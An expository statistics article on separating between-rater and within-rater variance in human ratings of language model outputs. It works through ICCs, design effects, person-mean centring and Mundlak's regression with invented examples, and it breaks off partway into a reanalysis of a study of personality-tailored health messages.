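# Between-rater and within-rater variance in human ratings of language model outputs

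## What a single rating is made of

Developers and researchers often evaluate language models by asking people to score their outputs, for example from 1 to 7 for helpfulness. They then use the average scores to decide which of two models, or two configurations of the same model, is better. Each model or configuration being evaluated is a *system*, each person who scores outputs is a *rater*, and each prompt, source text or conversation the systems respond to is an *item*.

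Some raters give high scores to nearly everything, and others almost never give them. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, is a regression that estimates how much of the variation in a set of ratings is between raters and how much is within each rater's own scores. These two kinds of variation affect comparisons between systems differently.

### The rating equation

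Evaluators usually store ratings with one row per score. In this invented example, three raters score the answers that systems A and B gave to two items.

| Rater | Item | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | A | 2 |
| Mara | 1 | B | 3 |
| Mara | 2 | A | 3 |
| Mara | 2 | B | 4 |
| Noor | 1 | A | 3 |
| Noor | 1 | B | 5 |
| Noor | 2 | A | 4 |
| Noor | 2 | B | 4 |
| Owen | 1 | A | 4 |
| Owen | 1 | B | 5 |
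| Owen | 2 | A | 5 |
| Owen | 2 | B | 6 |

System A averages 3.5 and system B averages 4.5. Any single score *y* in the table is a sum of seven terms:

*y* = *μ* + *S* + *I* + *R* + *RS* + *RI* + *e*

The last column below splits up the 5 that Noor gave system B on item 1.

| Term | Meaning | Noor's 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | Overall mean of all the ratings | 4.00 |
| *S* | System: how far this system's average lies from the overall mean | +0.50 |
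| *I* | Item: how far scores on this item lie from the overall mean, whoever rates and whichever system answers | −0.33 |
| *R* | Rater severity: below zero for a severe rater, above zero for a lenient one | 0.00 |
| *RS* | Rater-by-system interaction: this rater's particular liking or dislike for this system | 0.00 |
| *RI* | Rater-by-item interaction: this rater's particular reaction to this item | +0.33 |
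| *e* | Noise: whatever remains | +0.50 |

Severity and the rater-by-system interaction are easy to confuse. A severe rater marks every system down by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two equally good systems can receive different ratings because a harsher person rated one of them. In an interaction, raters disagree about the systems themselves. For example, one rater likes long, careful answers and another wants two sentences, so they rank the systems in opposite orders. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation ratings, lists differences in both harshness and stylistic preference among the ways raters diverge.

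The equation has no term for a system that does especially well on one item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives a longer version with a system-by-item interaction and a three-way interaction of system, item and rater. The shorter equation includes both in *e*, so *e* is not purely noise. Evaluators can estimate the system-by-item interaction separately whenever several raters score the same outputs, but separating the three-way interaction from noise would require the same rater to score the same output more than once, which evaluators seldom ask for. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) cautions that the residual in its own, simpler model also contains every interaction.

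### Between-rater and within-rater variance

Mara's four scores average 3, Noor's 4 and Owen's 5. *Between-rater variance* is the variance of such averages around the overall average. *Within-rater variance* is the variance of one rater's scores around that rater's own average, pooled over raters. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total that lies between raters:

ICC = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + within-rater variance)

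For the table the calculation runs as follows.

1. Each rater's scores deviate from that rater's average by −1, 0, 0 and +1 in some order, so each rater contributes a sum of squares of 2. The total is 6. Each rater has three degrees of freedom (four scores less one average), nine in all, and the within-rater variance is 6/9 = 0.67.
2. The averages 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 1. Part of that is chance, because an average of four varying scores itself varies, by 0.67/4 = 0.17. Subtracting it leaves a between-rater variance of 0.83.
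3. The ICC is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.67) = 0.56.

A little over half the variation, then, comes from differences between raters. Most of the other 44% comes from differences between the systems and between the items. Of the within-rater sum of squares of 6, the one-point difference between systems A and B accounts for 3, the difference between the items for 1.33, and interactions and noise for the remaining 1.67. When every rater sees both systems, the difference the evaluator is looking for is part of the within-rater variance, so an analyst who averages that variance away as noise loses the result.

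The ICC also doesn't measure whether raters agree on which system is better. If Owen had preferred system A, with his two scores on each item swapped, his average would still be 5 and his scores would be just as spread out, so the ICC would stay at 0.56. But system B's average advantage would drop from one point to a third of a point.

Most papers on rating reliability use "ICC" for the share of variance between the things rated, not between the raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 responses from a small language model and reported an ICC of 0.996. This is an agreement coefficient for the average of all nine raters, and it corresponds to about 0.965 for one rater. That leaves under 4% of the variance for differences in severity and every other kind of disagreement, so the between-rater ICC would be close to zero.

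Agreement coefficients can also come out too low. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected ratings of 200 film-recommendation dialogues between humans on 18 qualities. An agreement ICC from a model with no rater term was zero for 17 of the 18. When the model included a term for each rater, the dialogues' share of the variance in a single rating rose to between 0.12 and 0.30. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in rater severity. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both coefficients include severity in the total variance and should be similar when dialogues are assigned to raters at random. A problem in fitting the simpler model seems at least as likely, though the model should include a rater term under either explanation.

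### Crossed, nested and unbalanced designs

How well the terms of the equation can be told apart depends on who rated what.

In a *crossed* design, every rater scores every system's output on every item, as in the table above. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) uses this design. Three fluent Bangla speakers each scored the emojis that eight systems had chosen for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings with none missing. Because each rater scored each system 290 times, an analyst can estimate the rater-by-system interaction separately from the noise.

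In a *nested* design, each rater scores only one system. If Mara had scored only system A and Owen only system B, nobody could tell whether B's higher marks came from better answers or from Owen's leniency. Having the same two people rate more outputs would not help. Randomly assigning many raters to each system solves this problem because differences in severity average out.

Most crowdsourced evaluations are *unbalanced*, meaning that each rater sees only some of the outputs. In the film study, the 117 raters who remained after quality checks had each received nine of the 200 dialogues plus a control, and each dialogue had four to eight ratings. A multilevel model can handle this as long as the raters overlap in the outputs they score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that when one group scores material that nobody else does, the data become weakly linked and the estimates unstable,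 because it is hard to tell whether the group is harsh or its material is poor.

Losing a few ratings at random has little effect on variance estimates. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings with language models as the raters, deleted 3% of them at random, and found that no variance estimate changed by more than 0.001.

### Fixed effects, random effects and partial pooling

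An evaluator comparing systems A and B wants a conclusion about those two systems, so the analysis treats system as a *fixed effect* and estimates a value for each one. The evaluator is interested in Mara, Noor and Owen only as representatives of the people who might have done the rating, so the analysis treats rater as a *random effect*. It assumes that raters' severities come from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its variance.

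The simplest version gives each rater a *random intercept*, a personal baseline. For example, the primary model in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, has a fixed effect for the source of the answer (language model or clinician) and random intercepts for the patient case and the rater. With intercepts alone, the model assumes that every rater sees the same gap between the two sources. Adding a *random slope* for source lets that gap vary by rater, which is the rater-by-system interaction in another notation. Estimating this variation requires more than one rating per rater for each source, because with a single observation per person in each condition, variation in slopes is indistinguishable from random error (Barr, 2013, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear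 mixed-effects models*).

Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. In Kishore's simulation, three language models rated learners' written requests under four wordings of the instructions. Kishore estimated how well the averaged scores would reproduce the same ordering of the requests under other, equally acceptable raters and wordings. The coefficient was 0.93 with the raters treated as random and 0.98 with them treated as fixed, but the higher figure applies only to ratings by those three models. Items can also be treated as fixed or random. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider margins of error.

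Even when a model treats raters as random, a few raters give only an imprecise estimate of how much severity varies across the population of raters. Kishore's estimate of the severity variance among three raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

Random effects also change the estimate for each individual rater. One option is to take each rater's raw average at face value, which is rash when it rests on two scores. Another is to ignore the differences and give everybody the overall average. Multilevel models do something in between, *partial pooling*. The formula appears in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) for groups of people, and it carries over to raters:

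estimate = overall mean + *w* × (rater's average − overall mean)

where *w* = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + within-rater variance / number of ratings)

If the overall mean is 4 and both variances equal 1, a rater whose first two scores average 2 has a weight *w* of 0.67, and the model puts that rater's baseline at 2.67. If the average is still 2 after 26 scores, the weight is 0.96 and the baseline is 2.07. With few ratings, a low average is weak evidence of severity, because two poor outputs in a row would produce it too. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends partial pooling for benchmark results on similar grounds, since models that share no information between groups tend to overestimate effects.

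### Why ratings from one person are not independent

The usual standard error for an average assumes that ratings are independent. Two scores from Mara are not, since both reflect her severity. The ICC measures this intra-rater resemblance and equals the correlation between two ratings by the same person.

Suppose *n* raters give *m* ratings each. Severity varies only from rater to rater, so its contribution to the variance of the overall average is the between-rater variance divided by *n*. The within-rater contribution is the within-rater variance divided by *n* × *m*. Adding the two and comparing the sum with the textbook formula for *n* × *m* independent ratings gives the inflation factor, or *design effect*:

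1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains that medical researchers use the same factor to plan trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. The factor does not account for the further dependence that arises when raters rate the same items.

In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated 2,345 short health messages, about 26 each. With an ICC of 0.5, a little below the study's values for most of its questions, the factor is 1 + 25 × 0.5 = 13.5. The 2,340 ratings (90 × 26) therefore estimate the overall average about as precisely as 173 independent ratings would. If the between-rater and within-rater variances are both 1, the true standard error is 0.11, while the naive formula gives 0.03. Asking the same 90 people for twice as many ratings would raise the equivalent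 number of independent ratings only from 173 to 177.

Google's *LearnLM* (2024) accounts for this problem in its evaluation of tutoring systems. Each expert assessed each system several times, so the paper uses hierarchical regressions to avoid "artificially inflating our certainty".

### Why a difference between systems behaves differently

The factor of 13.5 does not apply to the comparison of systems when the same raters have seen both, and applying it there would adjust in the wrong direction. Subtracting a rater's average for A from the same rater's average for B cancels the severity term *R*, which is in both. If the rater saw both systems on the same items, the item terms *I* and *RI* cancel as well.

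Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked out the general rule for medical trials that recruit patients at several hospitals. With raters in place of hospitals, the factor for a difference between two groups is

1 + (*H* − 1) × ICC

where *H* (their *S*) measures how much the mix of the two groups varies from one rater to the next. When all raters have the same mix, *H* is zero and the factor falls to 1 − ICC. When each rater sees only one system and the two sides are equal in size, *H* equals *m* and the full inflation returns. Vierron and Giraudeau give an example with ten hospitals and an ICC of 0.10, in which the factor is 0.91 for a nearly even mix, 1.48 for a very uneven one and 4.28 for hospitals that belong wholly to one group.

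The gap is far wider at the ICCs common in ratings. If the between-rater and within-rater variances are both 1, the ICC is 0.5. When the 90 raters each score 13 outputs from system A and 13 from system B, the factor is 0.5 and the standard error of the difference is 0.04. When 45 raters each score 26 outputs from A and the other 45 each score 26 from B, the number of ratings is the same, but the factor is 13.5 and the standard error is 0.21. Leaving the rater out of the analysis makes chance differences look real in the second, nested design. In the first, balanced design, it inflates the standard error, so a real difference may go unnoticed. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* gives the inflation factor as 1/√(1 − ICC), which is a 41% increase at an ICC of 0.5.

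The rater-by-system interaction does not cancel, and Vierron and Giraudeau's model has no term for it. Suppose the gap between A and B varies across raters with a standard deviation of half a point. The standard error in the balanced design then rises from 0.04 to 0.07. Most of it now comes from disagreement among the 90 raters, which having each of them rate more outputs would not reduce. Any claim that B would also win with other raters has to account for that disagreement.

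## Estimating the within-rater and between-rater effects

Differences in rater severity cancel out of a comparison between systems only when every rater sees the same mix of systems. When the mix varies, averaging each system's scores can rank the better system lower.

### An evaluation worked by hand

Suppose three raters each score ten outputs on a scale from 1 to 7. The evaluator started with system A and added system B later, when the stricter raters were doing most of the scoring, so the raters saw the two systems in different proportions.

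| Rater | Outputs from A | Average for A | Outputs from B | Average for B | Share from B | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 2 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 6.10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.40 |

All three raters gave system B half a point more than system A. But B's fifteen scores average 4.4 and A's fifteen average 5.1, which puts B 0.70 points behind. B's average is lower because more than half of its scores came from rater 3, who marks everything low, while more than half of A's came from rater 1, who is lenient.

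Three numbers describe what is going on:

- The *within effect* is +0.50. This is how much the score rises when the same rater moves from an output by A to an output by B.
- The *between effect* is −4.5. This is the slope of the raters' averages on their person means, and the person mean here is the share of outputs that came from B. From each rater to the next, the share rises by 0.3 and the average falls by 1.35, and −1.35/0.3 = −4.5.
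- The *contextual effect* is the between effect minus the within effect, or −5.0. It compares raters with different mixes when they score the same system. Raters 1 and 2 differ by 0.3 in their share of B and by 1.5 in their scores for A, and −1.5/0.3 = −5.0.

Taken literally, the between effect compares a rater who saw only A with one who saw only B, but this evaluation had no such raters. Yaremych, Preacher and Hedeker (2021), in *Centering Categorical Predictors in Multilevel Models*, suggest dividing such a slope by ten. Raters' averages are then 0.45 lower for every additional ten percentage points of B among the outputs they rated.

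Within and between effects also have opposite signs in some real data. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2018) gives the example of American elections, where richer states tend to elect Democrats although richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans.

### Where the pooled figure comes from

The pooled difference of −0.70 is a weighted average of the within-rater and between-rater effects. The weights depend on how much the mix of systems varies within raters and between them.

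1. Let *x* be 0 for an output from A and 1 for an output from B. Rater 1's person mean is 0.2, so the eight A outputs deviate from it by −0.2 and the two B outputs by +0.8. The squared deviations add up to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. The same sum is 2.5 for rater 2 and 1.6 for rater 3, so the within weight is 5.7.
2. The three person means deviate from the overall share of 0.5 by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Each applies to ten ratings, so the between weight is 10 × (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 1.8.
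3. The weighted average is (5.7 × 0.5 + 1.8 × (−4.5)) / 7.5 = −0.70.

Bell and colleagues state the same rule in terms of the share of the variance in *x* that lies between raters, which here is 1.8/7.5 = 0.24. The pooled difference equals the within effect plus this share times the contextual effect, or 0.5 + 0.24 × (−5.0) = −0.70. Any share above 0.10 would have put B behind, so the pooled comparison would have picked the wrong system even if the raters' mixes had differed much less than they did.

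Textbooks call such a figure an "uninterpretable blend", a phrase that Enders and Tofighi (2007), in *Centering Predictor Variables in Cross-Sectional Multilevel Models*, take from Raudenbush and Bryk. The paper illustrates it with invented data on the working hours and well-being of fifteen employees in three workgroups. The correlation between hours and well-being is −0.86 in the raw data, but −0.22 when each employee's hours are measured relative to their workgroup's average. Most of the raw correlation arises because one workgroup has both longer hours and lower well-being than another.

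### The within-between regression

A multilevel model can estimate the two effects side by side if the analyst splits *x* into two predictors. One is the rater's person mean, *x̄*. The other is the deviation from it, *x* − *x̄*. Subtracting the person mean in this way is *person-mean centring*, and the regression is

rating = intercept + within effect × (*x* − *x̄*) + between effect × *x̄* + *u* + *s* × (*x* − *x̄*) + *e*

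The random intercept *u* is the part of a rater's average that the mix of systems doesn't explain. The random slope *s* is how much the rater's gap between the systems differs from the average gap, and *e* is noise. Bell and colleagues recommend this regression as the starting point for all multilevel analyses. Hofer and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their ratings of health messages.

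For the three raters, the intercept is 7.0, which is the predicted average score of a rater who saw only system A. The equation reproduces every average in the table. For example, Rater 1's average for system B is 7.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = 6.5.

Centring works because each rater's deviations add up to zero. A predictor that averages zero for every rater can't be correlated with anything that stays constant within a rater, including severity, so whatever makes rater 3 harsh can't enter the within effect. The centred categorical predictor still has only two values per rater (−0.2 and 0.8 for rater 1, −0.8 and 0.2 for rater 3), but Yaremych and colleagues show that the algebra is the same as for a continuous predictor.

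The analyst has to centre both *x* and the ratings. Subtracting each rater's average from the scores and then comparing the systems' pooled averages would give B an advantage of 0.38 instead of 0.50. Some translation contests do something close to this.

A simpler way to estimate the within effect is to give every rater a separate fixed intercept, which is what economists usually mean by a *fixed-effects model*. If the slope is the same for all raters, this gives exactly the same within effect and standard error as the within-between regression, but it doesn't estimate the between effect. An evaluator who only wants to know whether B beats A may not need the between effect. *The fixed versus random effects debate and how it relates to centering* (2020) connects the economists' debate over fixed and random effects with the psychologists' debate over how to centre predictors, which dealt with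 much the same problem under different names.

All of this is exact for a linear model that treats the scores as numbers. If the analyst models the scores as ordered categories or as yes/no judgements, adding the person mean doesn't separate the effects perfectly. Bell and colleagues report that other researchers found it difficult to simulate a case where the resulting bias was severe. The standard fixed-effects alternative isn't available for ordered categories, so they think the within-between regression may be the best method.

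### Mundlak's form

The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a version of this regression in 1978 that leaves *x* as it is and adds the person mean beside it. Multiplying out the brackets shows why the two versions agree:

within effect × (*x* − *x̄*) + between effect × *x̄* = within effect × *x* + (between effect − within effect) × *x̄*

The coefficient on the person mean is now the contextual effect. For the three raters the equation becomes 7.0 + 0.5*x* − 5.0*x̄*, which gives the same predictions as before. An analyst who expects a coefficient of −4.5 and gets −5.0 has not made an error, but has fitted this form instead of the earlier one.

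Mundlak wanted to remove the choice that economists thought they had to make between fixed and random effects. Lee's *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models* recounts Mundlak's objection to the sharp distinction between the two. The usual random-effects model assumes that the raters' intercepts are unrelated to the predictors, and the example breaks this assumption because the severe rater saw more of B. Once the regression includes the person means, the random-effects estimate of the within effect equals the fixed-effects estimate. *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections* (Baltagi and Wansbeek, 2025) calls this one of the best-known results in the econometrics of repeated measurements and also discusses it for unbalanced data.

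Applied researchers often fail to deal properly with the random effects assumption. *On ignoring the random effects assumption in multilevel models* reviewed 204 randomly drawn articles in organisational science and applied psychology and found that only 106 did so. The same article argues that centring is mostly unnecessary. This contradicts the advice of Yaremych and colleagues less than it seems to, because centring *x* leaves the within effect unchanged if the person mean is already in the regression. Centring matters a great deal if the person mean is left out, and random slopes add another difference between the centred and uncentred models.

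### Why a random intercept is not enough

Many analysts fit a random intercept for each rater, enter the system as an ordinary predictor and assume that this has dealt with severity. It has dealt with only part of it. The estimate is still a weighted average of the within and between effects, with less weight on the between effect than in the pooled comparison. Heckman (2023), in *Panel Data*, derives the formula, which in the notation used here is

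estimate = (5.7 × within effect + *θ* × 1.8 × between effect) / (5.7 + *θ* × 1.8)

where *θ* = noise variance / (noise variance + *n* × rater variance)

and *n* is the number of ratings per rater. The rater variance is the variance of the random intercepts. The three raters' scores for system A (6.0, 4.5 and 3.0) have a variance of 2.25, so take that as the rater variance and set the noise variance to 1. Then *θ* = 1/(1 + 22.5) = 0.043 and the estimate is 0.43. The sign is right, but the estimate is 0.07 too low. The table shows how the result depends on the variances and on *n*, with the raters' mixes held at 20%, 50% and 80%.

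| Noise variance | Rater variance | Ratings per rater | *θ* | Estimated advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −0.70 |
| 2.25 | 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.49 |

The first row is the pooled comparison. William & Mary's *The Random Effects Model* shows that a random-effects estimate reduces to ordinary regression when the groups don't vary. In the second row, swapping the two variances reduces system B's advantage by more than half. Larger differences in severity bring the estimate closer to the within-rater effect, because the model then gives less weight to comparisons across raters. More ratings per rater also bring it closer. The estimate therefore mixes the two effects most in crowdsourced evaluations, where each person scores only a few outputs.

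The formula weights each effect in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its squared standard error. With a noise variance of 1, the within effect has a standard error of 0.42 and a precision of 5.7. The between effect, with three raters whose severities have a variance of 2.25, has a standard error of 3.6 and a precision of about 0.08. When raters give unequal numbers of ratings, *θ* varies by rater, but *How Is Generalized Least Squares Related to Within and Between Estimators* (Biørn, 2001) shows that the estimate is still a weighted average built from within and between variation.

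In large datasets, the estimate without person-mean centring can be close to the within effect. Enders and Tofighi simulated 300 workgroups of 40 employees, with a within effect of −0.295 and a between effect of −0.608. Without centring, the estimate was −0.306. Yaremych and colleagues analysed the exam scores of 3,435 Scottish pupils in 148 schools. Pupils whose mother but not father had stayed in school until at least 16 scored 0.605 points higher than schoolmates whose parents had both left earlier. The between-school effect was 2.419, and the estimate without centring was 0.638.

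Bell and colleagues accept that a small bias can be worth it for a more precise estimate. For the three raters, the gain in precision would be too small to justify the bias. The random intercept model reduces the standard error by less than 1%, from 0.419 to 0.416, and changes the estimate by 0.07. With the variances swapped, the standard error falls by about 3% and the estimate falls by 0.27.

### When the split matters

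If every rater sees the same mix, the person mean is the same for all raters, so the between effect cannot be estimated. The pooled difference, the random-intercept estimate and the within effect are then equal. Yaremych and colleagues consider identical mixes unlikely in naturally occurring data but possible in experiments. Evaluators of language models usually control who rates what, so they can often give every rater the same mix. Centring then doesn't change the estimated gap, and the remaining modelling question is whether to include a random slope for the gap.

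If the system is picked at random for each output and each rater scores ten outputs, the share of a rater's outputs that come from system B varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.16. Severe raters are no more likely than lenient ones to get extra outputs from B, so across repetitions of the evaluation the between effect would average out to the within effect, and the contextual effect to zero. A model with a random intercept for each rater then gives an unbiased estimate, even without a term for the rater's share of outputs from B. This no longer holds if the mix itself changes how people score, for instance if a run of excellent answers makes a rater harder to please.

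The split is essential when the mix of outputs each rater sees depends on the rater. This can happen when raters choose their own tasks, when a system is added halfway through, when specialists rate one system and laypeople another, or when users rate the system they prefer. In a nested design, the within weight is zero, and no regression can recover the within effect.

Economists often use the *Hausman test* to check for problems. Bell and colleagues explain that it tests whether the within and between effects differ (that is, whether the contextual effect is zero), not whether a random-effects model is permissible, as many assume. The test has very little power with only a handful of raters. If severity has a variance of 2.25 regardless of the mix, the contextual effect of −5.0 has a standard error of about 3.6 and falls well short of significance. An evaluator who dropped the person mean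 because of this result would again get an estimate of 0.43.

The opposite error is also possible. The three averages happen to lie exactly on a straight line, so software fitting the within-between regression would find no leftover variation between raters. With a noise variance of 1, it would report a standard error of about 0.75 for the between effect, and the estimate of −4.5 would look firmly established even though it rests on only three raters. Enders and Tofighi advise choosing the form of centring based on the research question, not a test result. An evaluator asking which system is better wants the within effect whether or not the between effect differs significantly from it.

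### Letting the gap vary by rater

All three raters in the example prefer B by half a point. If their preferences were +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 instead, the within effect would still be 0.50, but rater 3 would prefer A. The random slope captures this rater-by-system interaction.

Leaving out the random slope mainly affects the standard error. Bell and colleagues simulated 32 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each and either 60 groups of 10 observations or 30 groups of 20. The standard errors were too small whenever slopes varied between groups and the analysis ignored this. "Robust" standard errors, a common safeguard, were hardly better. In one reanalysis, of a well-known study linking public debt to slower economic growth, adding a random slope left the estimate at −0.021 but tripled its standard error from 0.003 to 0.009.

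A random slope can also change the estimate itself. With a common slope, raters who saw the two systems more evenly get more weight, and the weights in the example are 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6. If only rater 2 preferred A, by half a point, the within effect would be 0.22, while a plain average of the three raters' gaps would be 0.17. Adding a random slope makes the weights more equal, especially when the raters' gaps differ a lot. Evaluators usually want this, because a rater who happened to get a lopsided batch is as much a member of the public as one who got a balanced batch.

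Bell and colleagues discuss an objection by Matuschek and colleagues that every random slope adds a variance, and usually covariances, and the data may be insufficient to estimate them. Three raters are certainly too few. As a compromise, Bell and colleagues suggest at least checking whether the main result holds when its slope can vary between raters, and a comparison of systems has only one main result to check. The number of raters this requires depends on statistical power.

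With a random slope, Mundlak's form and the centred form are no longer the same model. Asparouhov and Muthén (2018) explain that in Mundlak's form the slope multiplies the raw *x*, which contains the person mean, so each rater's personal preference *s* also adds *s* × *x̄* to the rater's average. They find this extra term difficult to interpret. Rights (2019), in *On the common but problematic specification of conflated random slopes*, describes it as a second kind of blending that affects the random part of the slope and that researchers rarely notice.

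The extra term makes some sense for a system label, because a rater who is especially fond of B will have a higher average after seeing more of B. But the model then uses differences among raters' averages, which mostly reflect severity, as evidence of how much raters disagree about the systems. Centring separates severity from this disagreement, though it may not change the estimates much in practice. In Enders and Tofighi's simulated workgroups, both forms gave a within effect of −0.294, with slope variances of 0.024 and 0.025.

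### More than two systems

With three or more systems, the analyst picks one as the reference and creates a 0/1 indicator for each of the others. Each indicator has its own person mean and its own centred version. Suppose a rater saw five outputs from A, three from B and two from C, with A as the reference. The person means are 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the centred values are:

| Output from | Centred indicator for B | Centred indicator for C |
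|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The within effect for each indicator is how much higher, on average, the same rater scores that system than A, and the difference between the two effects compares B with C. A different reference system would change the individual coefficients but not the overall test of whether the systems differ. Yaremych and colleagues warn that this test, which compares the fit of models with and without the indicators, is valid under full maximum likelihood but not under restricted maximum likelihood, the default in software such as R's lme4 package.

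Skipping the centring is riskier with more than two systems. With one predictor, the blended coefficient always lies between the within-rater and between-rater effects. Heckman notes that with several predictors it may not, so a blended estimate of B's advantage could fall outside both. The system indicators are also correlated, because an output from B can't be from C. Yaremych and Preacher (2024) found that correlation among predictors can badly bias slopes when any predictor is uncentred. Splitting every predictor into its within and between parts removed that bias from the estimated effects, but the standard errors and the variances of the random effects were still biased under some conditions.

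Evaluators should also centre any other variable that changes from one output to the next. If they adjust for whether the prompt was a coding question without centring that indicator, the adjustment will mix differences between prompts with differences between the people who received them. The same applies when they ask whether experts see a larger gap between two systems than laypeople do. Enders and Tofighi recall a study of mathematics teaching in which the effect of the teaching method seemed to depend on pupils' ability. In a 1975 reanalysis, Cronbach and Webb separated pupil effects from classroom effects and found that the apparent pattern came from differences between classrooms, not from pupils' ability.

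### Person means that are only estimates

In the three-rater example, the evaluator knows which system wrote each output, so the share of outputs from B that each rater saw is exact. That share is less reliable as an estimate of something more lasting, such as how often a user tends to choose B, because ten choices give only a rough idea of that tendency.

The formula for the weight *w* in partial pooling also measures how reliable such a person mean is. In the example *x* has a within-rater variance of 0.211, so chance adds about 0.021 to the variance of a share based on ten outputs. The observed shares have a variance of 0.09. The remaining 0.069 is variation in the underlying tendencies, and the reliability is 0.069/0.09 = 0.77. The chance part of the share pulls the observed between effect towards the within effect:

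observed between effect = 0.77 × underlying between effect + 0.23 × within effect

Solving for the underlying effect gives about −6.0 instead of −4.5. The within effect needs no correction.

One remedy is *latent mean centring*, which treats each person mean as unknown and estimates it together with the rest of the model. *Latent mean centering with brms*, by Vuorre, provides R code for it. Another remedy, which Bell and colleagues mention, is to shrink the person means of raters with few ratings towards the overall mean. Both remedies are more useful for predictors such as answer length or the rater's own judgement of tone than for a system label. Yaremych and colleagues also warn about categories that crudely stand in for a continuous quantity, such as answers sorted into "long" and "short". In simulations by Asparouhov and Muthén, estimates of the between effect for such predictors were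 biased unless the analyst centred on latent means.

### What a between effect can mean

We can't tell from the thirty ratings why raters who saw more of B gave lower scores, because several explanations would produce the same −4.5. In the story above, the severe raters and B both arrived late. But B's outputs might instead have made people stricter about everything, or the late raters might have been specialists who noticed more mistakes.

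Mundlak's standard example has the same structure. In a version from a class note at CEMFI, a graduate school of economics, an economist wants to know how much extra labour raises a farm's output. Farmers know how good their soil is and hire accordingly, but the economist can't see the soil. Comparing farms therefore mixes the effect of labour with that of soil. Comparing the same farm in two seasons removes the effect of soil, because the soil doesn't change. In a rating study, a rater's severity plays the same role as the soil.

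An analyst might add profession or years of experience to the regression, but this adjusts only for the traits recorded, and their coefficients also rest on comparisons between people. In *Time Invariant Variables in the Mundlak and Hausman-Taylor Panel Data Models*, Baltagi and Liu (2026) show that Mundlak's regression yields the between estimate for such fixed traits. When unobserved differences between people are related to the predictors, that estimate doesn't converge on the true value as the sample grows, while the within estimates do. Bell and colleagues defend between effects as descriptions, as long as readers treat them as proxies for a range of unmeasured differences.

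The within effect can also be biased, because centring removes only what is constant within a rater. If raters grow stricter as they tire and B's outputs tend to come last, every rater's scores for B will be too low, and so will the within effect. The same happens if B gets the harder prompts. Shuffling the order of the outputs and giving both systems the same prompts protect against these biases.

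## Personality-tailored health messages: a within-between analysis

In February 2026, Hofer and colleagues used the within-between regression to test whether a language model writes better health messages when it knows the reader's personality. They found no within effect on any of 17 questions and between effects on 14 of them, and they suggested that tailoring works through repeated exposure. The within result is well supported, but the between effects probably arise because the regression was fitted without an intercept.

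### How the messages were written and rated

The messages were short encouragements to exercise, of the kind an app sends when it detects a good moment. Ninety people recruited online each described five situations from the previous week, including what they were doing, how stressed they felt and whether they had already exercised. Eight systems, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then responded to each situation as if it were happening now.

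The eight systems used four methods of producing a message, each with and without the reader's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One method used a basic prompt, one added examples from other users (*few-shot* prompting), one used a model trained further on examples (*fine-tuning*), and one looked up the most similar cases in a database (*retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG).

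Each system first scored from 1 to 5 how advisable it was to send a message, and wrote one only if the score was at least 3. The 3,600 decisions produced 2,345 messages, about 26 per rater. The fine-tuned systems were the least likely to send a message, and the odds of sending were 1.42 times higher for systems that were not given the traits.

Raters differed in their person means, here the share of their messages that came from systems with personality information, only because of these decisions. Each rater could have received at most 20 tailored and 20 untailored messages. The shares ranged from 40% to 57%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a rater who received 26 messages, one standard deviation is less than one message, and the full range is about 10 to 15 tailored messages.

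Raters answered 16 questions about each message on a scale from 1 to 7. Four were about personalisation, five about quality and seven about emotions such as happiness or annoyance. Six more questions gave an empathy score from 0 to 100.

### The cumulative logit model

A rater's step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Hofer and colleagues therefore fitted a *cumulative logit model*, which uses only the order of the ratings. They used Bambi, a Python package for Bayesian regression. Bambi's *Ordinal Regression*, a guide to these models, explains them in terms of an unobserved continuous scale of opinion. Six *thresholds*, *τ*₁ to *τ*₆, cut the scale into seven stretches, one for each rating. The probability of a rating of *k* or lower is

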